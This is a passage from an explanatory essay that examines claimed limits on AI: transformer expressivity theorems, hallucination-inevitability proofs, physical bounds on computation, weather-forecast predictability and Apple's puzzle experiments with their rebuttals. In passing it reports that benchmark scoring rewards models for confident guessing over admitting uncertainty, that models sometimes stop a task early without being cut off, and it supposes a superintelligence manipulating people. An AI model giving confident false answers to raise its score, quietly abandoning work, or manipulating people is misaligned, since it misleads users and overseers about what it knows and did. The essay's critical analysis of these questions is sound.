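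The proof replaces the layer with three people. Xavier knows whom the question is about, Grace has a list of everyone's father, and Faye has a list of everyone's birthday. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace tells him who the father is. Faye doesn't know whose birthday he needs, so she has to send her whole list. With n people and n possible answers, there are nⁿ possible lists, and it takes n log₂ n bits to tell them apart. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier will answer some question wrong for one of those lists.

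In a real attention layer, Faye's part of the prompt reaches the position that answers only as a set of weighted averages. Each of the layer's H *heads*, which compute attention separately, passes on d + 1 numbers of p bits each. The layer must therefore make errors if

$$H(d+1)\,p \;<\; n \log_2 n$$

Peng and colleagues also show that if the layer can carry only half the necessary bits, it is wrong at least one time in six, averaged over all possible lists and questions.

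GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had 96 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. With 16 bits per number, the left side is about 198,000 bits, and the right side doesn't exceed this until the prompt covers about 14,000 people. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a prompt that long would not have fit. The theorem also covers only a single layer, and GPT-3 had 96.

Peng and colleagues suspected that adding layers wouldn't remove the weakness. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) later proved a version of this for any fixed number of layers L, without relying on a conjecture. A transformer with L layers can't compose a sequence of L functions unless its width grows as a power of the prompt length. They also show that L + 1 layers can do the same task with very little width, and so can a single layer that writes L intermediate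 steps. For two layers as wide as GPT-3's, the bound takes effect only when the prompt reaches about 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens. The difficulty may start at much shorter lengths, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

Quanta Magazine reported that the proof means some compositional problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs". This is right for a transformer of fixed size that answers in one pass, but wrong for transformers as a group. The proof provides a different task for each number of layers, and adding one more layer is enough to solve that task.

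Switching designs may not help either. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the one-layer bound to *state-space models*, an alternative to transformers that must also compress its input into a limited number of bits.

### The budget of an agent

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw a much broader conclusion from a simpler argument. It concerns *agents*, language models that carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing software with little supervision. Given a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, attention compares every token with every other, which takes on the order of N²d operations whatever the prompt asks for. Sikka and Sikka infer that a model can't do any task that needs more operations than this. They conclude that an agent will "unavoidably hallucinate" on tasks that take n³ steps or more, where n is a size smaller than N. They also conclude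 that a second agent can't reliably check the first one's work.

The argument is right that a procedure that stops after a certain number of steps can't do a task that needs more. A theorem from 1965 guarantees that such tasks exist, whatever the limit. The argument's mistakes are about how many steps the procedure can take.

One of the paper's examples is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. But the prompt has to contain both matrices, or 2n² numbers, so N is at least 2n² and N²d is at least 4n⁴d. The task is therefore well within the budget given by the paper's formula.

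The formula is also a poor estimate for short prompts. Sikka and Sikka measured 109,243,372,873 operations when a small Llama model processed 17 tokens. This model represents each token by 3,072 numbers, so N²d is only about 890,000. Almost all of these operations come from multiplying by the model's 3.2 billion weights, which the formula leaves out.

More importantly, N²d is the cost of one pass, and the model makes a pass for every token it writes. If it writes N more tokens and starts each pass from scratch, the total comes to about 7N³d/3, which is already cubic. That figure flatters the model, though, because most of the work is repetition. Real systems store their results for earlier tokens, so a new token only has to be compared with the text so far. With storage, the total cost of attention after M new tokens is about

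$$\left(N^2 + NM + \frac{M^2}{2}\right) d$$

If the model writes as many tokens as the prompt contains, so that M equals N, the total is 2.5N²d, only 2.5 times the budget of a single pass. Writing those tokens still lets the model work in sequence, which the five cups require. But M can be much larger than N. A model that writes a million tokens in response to a prompt of 1,000 has about 500,000 times the budget of a single pass. Without a cap on M, no fixed power of N limits the total.

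Sikka and Sikka briefly discuss models that write long chains of thought, and say they don't believe these models avoid the limit. They argue that each step still has the same low complexity, but so does each step of any long calculation. They also argue that models are allowed far fewer reasoning tokens than many tasks would need. This is a fair point about tasks that require exponentially growing amounts of computation, but developers choose how many tokens to allow.

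Agents can also run programs. As an example of impossible checking, Sikka and Sikka use the claim that a certain route through 20 cities is the shortest. They count about 10¹⁷ possible routes, which would take years to compare at a billion a second. A method from 1962 finds the best routes through small groups of cities and reuses them for larger groups. It needs about 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. The agent's own computation only has to cover writing a page of code and reading the result.

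Sikka and Sikka rule this out by requiring a check that uses no shortcuts, a condition no customer would impose. Solving the hardest large instances exactly may still take an unmanageable number of steps, but if so, that is true for every computer and every person. They also concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". An agent that calls one model a thousand times and passes on its notes is very close to such a group of models.

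### Proofs that some error is unavoidable

When a language model states something plausible but false, researchers call it a *hallucination*. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can be free of them. They use *diagonalisation*, the trick behind the halting problem. List all the models and all the prompts, then define the correct answer to each prompt as something other than what the model with the same number says:

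| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Correct" answer | no | yes | no |

Each model is wrong about at least one prompt. A stronger version of the proof makes the correct answer to prompt k differ from the answers of models 0 through k, so every model is wrong about infinitely many prompts. The list can include every model that anyone could train, at every stage of its training.

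The proof is valid, but Xu and colleagues choose its "correct" answers to contradict the models, regardless of the facts. A real fact, such as the capital of France, doesn't depend on what a model says. Their proof shows that no model can be right in every imaginable world. They then argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so real models must hallucinate too. This argument has the same gap as van Rooij and colleagues' theorem about learning, since the real world needn't be one where a given model fails. If people answer questions by a computable process, the proof also applies to them.

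Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model doesn't hallucinate when it refuses to answer, and that their general theorem doesn't apply to models that get information from outside their training examples, for instance from a database or a search engine.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use diagonalisation to argue that larger models can't avoid hallucination either. Their proof that each model makes infinitely many errors contains a slip. It pairs prompt k with the model whose number is the remainder of k divided by k + 1, but this remainder is always k, so the proof guarantees only one error per model. Xu and colleagues' construction fixes this.

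Mohsin and colleagues also argue from the halting problem, which is better because the correct answers are real facts about programs. Suppose a model answered "halts" or "loops" for every program and was wrong about only finitely many. A programmer could correct those answers with a table of exceptions and would have a perfect halting test, which is impossible. So the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. This proof assumes that the model always answers, and a model that may say "I don't know" can avoid all these errors. Mohsin and colleagues count a refusal as a failure too, but it is a failure to answer rather than a false statement.

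### How often the errors must occur

Infinitely many errors can be extremely rare. Suppose users type the first prompt on a list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on forever. A model that answers the first 20 correctly and all the others wrongly makes infinitely many errors, but users see one about once in a million prompts.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this observation in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They show that, given enough correct training examples, a learning method exists that makes the probability of an error arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are and however often each prompt occurs. The method is to memorise the examples. Very long prompts are rare, so the learner can ignore them, and with enough data every shorter prompt will almost certainly appear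 in training with its answer.

Nobody could use this method, because it needs too much data. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters and spaces, and most prompts are longer. Suzuki and colleagues show that a learner that assumes nothing about the correct answers can't avoid needing data on this scale, so a practical system needs an inductive bias. They aim to show that diagonalisation can't explain the errors that people actually see. If a chatbot often invents court cases, the cause is its data or its learning method. The guarantee assumes that future prompts resemble the training prompts, so it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately searches for the rare failures.

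Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive actual error rates for *base models*, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training. Producing only true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so they use the base model as a judge. It counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement more than a certain probability. The test consists half of true statements from the training distribution and half of random false ones. They prove that

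$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- err is the probability that the model's output is false.
- err_judge is the share of the test statements that it misjudges.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. A person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones, so for birthdays their ratio is small.
- δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. The usual training of base models keeps it small.

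If a kind of fact follows no pattern, the model can't infer the cases it hasn't seen, and it will get many of them wrong. An estimate that goes back to Turing puts the chance that the next fact will be new at roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the sample. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, even if the data contains no errors.

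Unlike the diagonal proofs, this one predicts how often a model will be wrong about ordinary questions, but it applies to a narrower class of models. Kalai and colleagues write that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", and give the example of a program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". The program never says anything false, and the bound allows this because the program's δ is large.

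The definition of an error matters too. In an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything that the source of the training text could contain. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a model trained on Wikipedia then "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. A new, correct proof would count as an error, so a bound of this kind can't show that models are unable to discover anything true. In the 2025 paper, errors can be defined as falsehoods instead.

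Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain after later training largely to how people score models. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, guessing never lowers a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should then say "I don't know", because answering would earn it 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average.

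Refusing to answer a hard problem doesn't make the problem easier. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a request to decrypt a message when decryption is computationally intractable. No model, however capable, can be expected to produce the text, but it can refuse, and a refusal doesn't count as an error under the theorem.

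## Limits set by physics, with weather forecasting as a worked case

The laws of physics limit how much computation any machine, including a brain, can do with a given supply of energy, matter and time. These limits apply to every design, whereas proofs about transformers may no longer apply once the design changes. To derive a limit on performance from a limit on computation, one also has to know how much computation the task needs.

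### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and a computer resets it to 0. Where there were two possible states there is now one, so the cell's entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, has fallen by k ln 2 (k is Boltzmann's constant). By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. They gain it as heat, and at temperature T the minimum is

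$$E = kT \ln 2$$

At 300 K, or about 27 °C, this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Dividing a machine's power by that number gives the maximum number of bits it can erase per second. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power available to the computing hardware in the largest machines, usually to within a factor of 1.4. Its November update ranks a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic first, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2.

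| Machine | Power | Most erasures per second at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 W | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 3.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 3.6 × 10²⁹ |

Present machines are far from these figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ multiplications or additions a second at 16-bit precision, so each operation at Colossus 2 would use roughly 240 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. An ordinary multiplying circuit erases perhaps a thousand bits per operation, so Landauer's limit would still allow a 200,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency.

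The brain isn't near the physical limit of energy efficiency either. If each of its 10¹⁴ connections passes ten signals a second, which is a generous estimate, each signal uses about seven million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase anything to compute. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 leaves three possibilities for the inputs, so the gate has lost information. A gate that passes on its inputs along with the result loses no information, and a machine made of such gates can run backwards. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way. The machine records every intermediate step, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record.

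In principle, reversible computing can make the energy per operation arbitrarily small. But the machine needs extra memory to store a record of its steps, and it has to run slowly to avoid losses similar to friction. It also has to erase bits whenever it corrects random errors. A colder chip uses less energy to erase each bit, but in surroundings at 300 K the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

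### Operations per kilogram, and the speed of light

Two further bounds hold even for reversible computers. The first dates from 1962, when Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's formula for the energy in a mass, mc², with the quantum relation between energy and frequency. He concluded that no machine can process more than mc²/h bits a second, where m is the machine's mass and h is Planck's constant. This is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram.

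A later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin puts this on firmer ground. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs a minimum time to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. As Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, states the consequence,

$$\text{operations per second} \le \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

where ħ is h divided by 2π. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop" of one kilogram and one litre. Setting E equal to mc² gives 4mc²/h, which *Molecular Electronics* works out as 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Such a laptop would need its entire mass in the form of usable energy, about as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases, so nobody should expect to buy one.

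The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a machine can respond to each other. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so if every step of a calculation has to wait for a signal from a chip a kilometre away, the machine can't do more than about 300,000 steps a second, however fast its chips are. Adding chips doesn't speed up such a calculation, and may slow it down by making the building larger.

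Brains are much further from this limit than machines are. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a head. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time. (For tasks that involve experiments or institutions, waiting for those usually matters far more than either delay.)

### A ceiling on resources

All these bounds restrict R, the resources in a limit claim, but they do not directly restrict b, the level of performance. To derive a limit on b from a limit on R, one must show that the task requires a certain number of operations.

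This is possible for some tasks, such as finding a secret 256-bit key when no method is better than trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. With one erasure per key, the New Carlisle data centre would need at least 10⁴⁰ years. At one operation per key, Lloyd's laptop would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe. Even this limit depends on the method, since a quantum computer could in principle finish in about 2¹²⁸ steps.

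Nobody has a comparable count for proving theorems, designing drugs or running a company, but a brain's resources are enough to do these things as well as people do. Physics allows a building to perform tens of millions of times as many erasures per second as a brain, so the bounds give no reason to place the limit on intelligence near human ability. They also don't show that machines can go far beyond it, because the extra computation might produce much better plans or only slightly better ones, depending on the task.

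### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is more informative, because here an argument from physics leads to a particular number, and the number is close to what forecasters already achieve. The claim is that no machine can usefully forecast daily weather beyond about two weeks. In full:

- C is every physical system, including people and machines that nobody has built.
- R is any amount of computing, plus any instruments that leave some error, however small, in the starting picture of the atmosphere.
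- T is to forecast the large-scale weather map for a particular day more than 14 days ahead, using only information available when the forecast starts.
- b is an average *anomaly correlation* of 0.6.

Anomaly correlation compares forecast departures from what is normal for the place and time of year with the actual departures. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for a guess unrelated to the outcome. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for a useful forecast. Forecasters typically calculate the score for the pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up, where winds steer the weather below. Since T concerns particular days, a correct forecast that next summer will be hotter than average doesn't count against the claim.

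The argument comes from Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, and people often run two versions of it together. The simpler one, from his work of 1963, is that the atmosphere is *chaotic*, so small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is E₀ and errors double every d days, the error after t days is

$$E(t) = E_0 \, 2^{t/d}$$

A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some level E_max. Solving for the time at which this happens gives

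$$t^* = d \, \log_2 \frac{E_{max}}{E_0}$$

Halving E₀ adds exactly d to t*, whatever E₀ was before. Errors of the present size double in about a day, so twice the accuracy adds about one day to the forecast, and a thousand times the accuracy adds about ten. These gains are small compared with the improvements in instruments they require, but t* can be as long as anyone likes if E₀ is small enough, so ordinary chaos doesn't produce a limit of two weeks.

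Lorenz's argument of 1969 does. It says that errors grow faster at smaller scales. An error in the position of a cloud ruins the forecast of that cloud within hours, then of the storm around it, then of the weather system around the storm. In the kind of turbulence he considered, a swirl half the size takes about 63% as long to turn over. If errors need five days to spread through the largest weather patterns (a number chosen for illustration), and proportionately less at each smaller scale, the total is

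$$5 + 5(0.63) + 5(0.63)^2 + \dots = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

This sum is finite even though it has infinitely many terms. Someone who measures the atmosphere accurately down to the sixth term gets 12.7 days of forecast. Measuring down to the eleventh, with instruments that resolve swirls 32 times smaller, adds less than a day.

The full argument needs three premises:

1. Every measurement of the atmosphere has some error.
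2. The smaller an error is, the faster it grows, so even a tiny one soon ruins the forecast at small scales.
3. Errors at small scales spread upwards strongly enough to ruin the large-scale forecast within about two weeks.

Nobody disputes the premise about measurement. The other two premises describe how air behaves, and the main evidence for them comes from computer models that solve the equations of fluid flow.

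### Evidence from physics-based models

Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), ran such a model, ICON, with initial errors ranging from today's level down to a thousandth of it. Down to about a tenth, each reduction extended the forecast as the formula for ordinary chaos predicts. Below that, the errors grew faster the smaller they were, so the gains shrank and the forecast horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. A finer version of the model, which simulates storm clouds directly, showed that the fast growth of tiny errors comes from areas of heavy rain. Within 12 hours, the spread between forecasts, measured by the variance of the wind, had grown about 100,000-fold. That version needed too much computing power to simulate more than three days, so the estimate of 12 to 13 days comes from coarser versions.

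The two-week figure depends on the model and on the definition of a useless forecast, which Selz and Craig call arbitrary. Vonich and Hakim trace the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model and extrapolated from that rate. Later simulations that started from nearly identical states stopped resembling each other after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averages over many forecasts, which cancel out some random errors, have kept some skill for about 23 days. The two-week limit is therefore a rough estimate from simulations, far less certain than the proofs about Turing machines.

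### Thirty days with hindsight

Machine learning, once thought hopeless for weather forecasting, challenged the limit. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) recall that Lorenz was sceptical of forecasting from past data alone, and that one later estimate put the data required at 10³⁰ years. That estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the records for a near-copy of today's weather and predicts that the same weather will follow. Neural networks can combine patterns from different times and places, and they now rival the best physics-based models after learning from about 40 years of data. The estimate may have been right for forecasts based on near-copies, but it didn't apply to every method that learns from data.

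GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, takes two weather maps six hours apart and predicts the next one. Repeating this gives a forecast of any length. Vonich and Hakim used it to look for better starting maps. They began with the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at some moment in 2020, ran GraphCast forward and compared its output with what had happened. They calculated how a small change to each number in the starting maps would affect the error, adjusted the numbers to reduce the error, and repeated the process hundreds of times. They fitted two days of weather at first, then extended the period three days at a time.

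Fitting over 14 days for each of 732 starting times reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, the fitting covered 32 days and the calculations used more decimal places. These forecasts stayed above an anomaly correlation of 0.6 for 27.5 days and still showed some skill at 33 days.

This does not mean a machine has exceeded b on T, because T allows only information available at the start, and making these starting maps requires knowing the weather for the next 32 days. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that finding such maps in real time is an open problem. They use the result to question the premises. This version of GraphCast works on a grid of roughly 100 kilometres, so it leaves out storm clouds. They argue that if errors at that scale ruined the large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting map should let GraphCast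 follow the real atmosphere for four weeks. They infer that small-scale errors may affect the large scale only weakly.

Another possible explanation is chaos. If errors double every day, a change of one part in a billion at the start grows to full size after 30 days. Someone who already knows the outcome can use such changes to steer the forecast towards it, and two starting maps contain more than ten million numbers to adjust. Similarly, a programmer could find a setting for a random number generator that reproduces last week's lottery draw without getting any better at predicting the next one.

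Several details of the experiment fit this explanation. Longer windows required finer adjustments, which is why Vonich and Hakim needed the extra decimal places. When they fitted only 14 days, errors after day 14 again grew at the rate typical of ordinary forecasts. The 27.5 days of useful skill lie within the 32 days they fitted.

But hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather balloon measurements suggest that the standard reconstruction makes part of this circulation too weak. Vonich and Hakim also gave the 14-day maps to another neural network, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Its four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the adjustments evidently corrected real mistakes in the starting maps, but much of the gain came from compensating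 for GraphCast's faults.

### Models without butterflies

Two years before that experiment was published, Selz and Craig (2023) had given a reason to distrust neural networks on this question. They started sets of Pangu-Weather forecasts with differences a thousandth the size of today's initial errors. Such small differences grow very rapidly in ICON, but in Pangu-Weather they grew at about the same slow rate as large ones, and after three days the spread was smaller than ICON's by a factor of about 100,000. Anyone who relied on Pangu-Weather would wrongly conclude that better measurements can extend forecasts indefinitely.

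Their 2026 study tested six neural or partly neural models, and none reproduced the fast growth in a physically consistent way. GraphCast's apparent limit of 15 to 17 days came from rounding errors in the computer, not from simulated storms. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because three of the four started with so much small-scale spread that it had no room to grow. All these tests also start from the same date in June 2021.

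A long forecast by GraphCast can't show that small errors are harmless in the atmosphere, because GraphCast lacks the process that is supposed to make them harmful. Vonich and Hakim reply that they scored their forecasts against the real atmosphere, where that process operates if it exists. But they made the forecasts with hindsight, which weakens their reply.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer an explanation for why neural networks miss the butterfly effect and still forecast well. They trained networks on an artificial system devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables that represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables at long intervals forecast accurately but showed no butterfly effect. Networks given all the variables at short intervals reproduced something like the effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

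Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. It consists of four networks with different time steps. The network with a 24-hour step gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one with a one-hour step shows error growth resembling the butterfly effect and is useful for only two days. Apparently a network can learn the average influence of small-scale weather without simulating it, and so avoid amplifying its own small errors.

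This is a reason to expect better forecasts within the two-week range. It doesn't establish that anyone can forecast the real atmosphere further ahead, because storms left out of a model still occur. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do think theories of predictability need another look, and they warn against assuming that physics-based models are right wherever the two kinds of model disagree.

The premise now in dispute is that small-scale errors spread upwards strongly enough to ruin the large-scale forecast within about two weeks. The ICON results support it, and Vonich and Hakim's results are at most suggestive evidence against it. Running a physics-based model from their optimised starting maps, as they propose, would be an informative test. Useful 20-day forecasts, issued in advance and sustained over a year, would refute the claimed limit.

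If the premise is wrong, forecasting still has a limit, but a higher one. When errors double every day, forecasting one more day ahead requires measurements twice as accurate. Measurements 10²⁰ times more accurate than today's would extend forecasts by about 66 days, and quantum uncertainty rules out perfect measurements.

### Chaos outside the weather

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, uses chaos to argue against the idea that a superintelligence could do almost anything. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. Heninger and Johnson reply that an intellect with only approximate knowledge of a chaotic system soon becomes unable to predict it, however well it calculates, because intelligence can't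 recover information missing from the measurements.

They qualify this argument by noting that the statistics of events may be predictable even when particular events are not, as with climate, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

The essay is more speculative about the brain. Single neurons and small neural networks can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether brains amplify atomic-scale uncertainty into differences in behaviour. If they do, a superintelligence would find it harder to predict a person's reactions, and so harder to manipulate that person precisely over a long period. Heninger and Johnson also suggest that simulating a brain might then require far more detail, perhaps down to individual proteins or atoms.

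One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that good plans don't have to depend on predicting the unpredictable. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 °C without a weather forecast. The commenter added that a machine can be far better than people without being omniscient. Both points seem right, and they narrow the conclusion to tasks that require a long-range forecast of a chaotic system.

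Another comment in the same discussion responds to the argument about simulating brains. According to the comment, chaos could only be useful in a brain as a source of randomness, which a program can get from a random number generator.

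## Experiments in which AI systems fail

The laws of physics allow machines to do far more computation than they do now, so people who think a task is beyond AI usually cite experiments in which AI systems failed at it. Such a failure is strong evidence only if a capable system would probably have passed, so most of the effort in making this argument goes into ruling out other reasons for the failure.

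### Capability and performance

Babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised that it doesn't fall. Yet they drop their favourite toys, perhaps only because they can't control their hands well. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) uses this example in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* to distinguish performance, what a system does in a test, from competence, the knowledge behind it. Capability is similar to competence, but we can attribute it to a machine without deciding what the machine knows.

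Firestone argues that researchers who study infants and animals routinely allow for obstacles to performance, while those who compare people with machines seldom do. For example, some image-recognition networks confidently label certain patterns of stripes and swirls "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "stripes". When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similarly restricted choice, they chose the same labels as the networks more often than chance would predict.

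Removing the obstacles can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are wrong for it, so researchers raised one called Nim among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone's example for machines is an experiment in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine stayed at or near chance, though they easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched. People and networks chose from the same two answers, and blurred vision couldn't explain the result, so Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep. The experiment is good evidence about networks of that design and training, but it doesn't show whether other designs would fail.

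For language models, the main rival explanations of a failure are these:

- The correct answer is longer than the harness allows, or the model stops early.
- The model lacks a tool, such as a calculator, that it would have in normal use.
- The item has no solution, or the scoring program rejects correct ones.
- The instructions ask for something other than what the scorer checks.
- People would fail too, so the result reveals no gap between people and machines.

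Researchers often neglect the comparison with human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" to the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that accurate claims about an algorithm depend on measuring people rigorously on the same task.

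### How much a run of failures shows

Suppose a system succeeds with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% when

$$p > 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*: if a system fails n independent trials out of n, its success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Twenty-five straight failures put the rate below about 12%, and getting below 1% takes 300.

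A system that succeeds 10% of the time can be very useful. If a computer can check the answers, the system will produce at least one correct answer in 30 attempts about 96% of the time. Twenty-five failures don't rule out a 10% success rate.

The rule bounds the success rate only for the set-up that produced the failures, not for the same model with a different prompt, more time or a calculator, or for a later model. Repeating one puzzle 25 times measures the success rate only on that puzzle, which may be unusually hard.

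### The Apple puzzles

The best-known recent experiment of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models began to collapse at seven or eight discs, or 127 to 255 moves.
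- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a narrow strip by sliding forward or jumping over one another. The models collapsed at around four of each colour, which takes 24 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own is there too. The models mostly collapsed at three pairs, which takes 11 moves.
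- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order. Some models coped with fairly large versions, but by 30 blocks accuracy had fallen to zero.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 alongside its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size, gave the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator.

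On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and every model scored zero on large ones. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". By the rule of three, no successes in 25 samples puts a model's success rate below about 12% on that puzzle, at that size and in that test setup. It would take a further argument to show that a fundamental barrier causes the failures.

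### Objections to the experiment

The first objection was that the solutions were too long for the models' output limits. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with Claude Opus, estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit has room for the 12-disc solution but not the 13-disc one. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also put the ceiling at about 13 discs and incorrectly say that this matches the reported failures. The models were already failing at eight discs, where the whole solution takes about 2,550 tokens.

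Lawsen acknowledges the mismatch and suggests that the models stopped early without being cut off. He cites an output that breaks off "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain the early wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight discs, and within about the first 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 discs.

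Lawsen's second objection was plainly right. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the original study scored models as failing it. Shojaee and colleagues removed those items too. However, most of the models had already failed the solvable puzzle with three pairs. Lawsen also writes that the models lost marks for correctly recognising impossible puzzles. This is doubtful, because when Khan and colleagues tested o4-mini without tools, it sometimes also called solvable versions "logically impossible", such as five pairs with a boat for three.

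A less obvious fault in the instructions is that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, while the simulator accepted any valid one. Lawsen points out that a model might have wasted effort looking for the shortest solution, though he didn't test whether different wording helps.

A similar problem affects one of the study's most quoted findings, that models did no better when the prompt contained an algorithm for the puzzle. For Checker Jumping, the algorithm is just to try every legal move and back out of dead ends, so a model that receives it still has to do the whole search. The Hanoi algorithm does specify the moves, but it is recursive. To move ten discs, you first move nine, and to move nine, you first move eight. Following it without running code means keeping track of many unfinished steps at once. So the finding is weaker evidence than it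 seems that models can't follow instructions.

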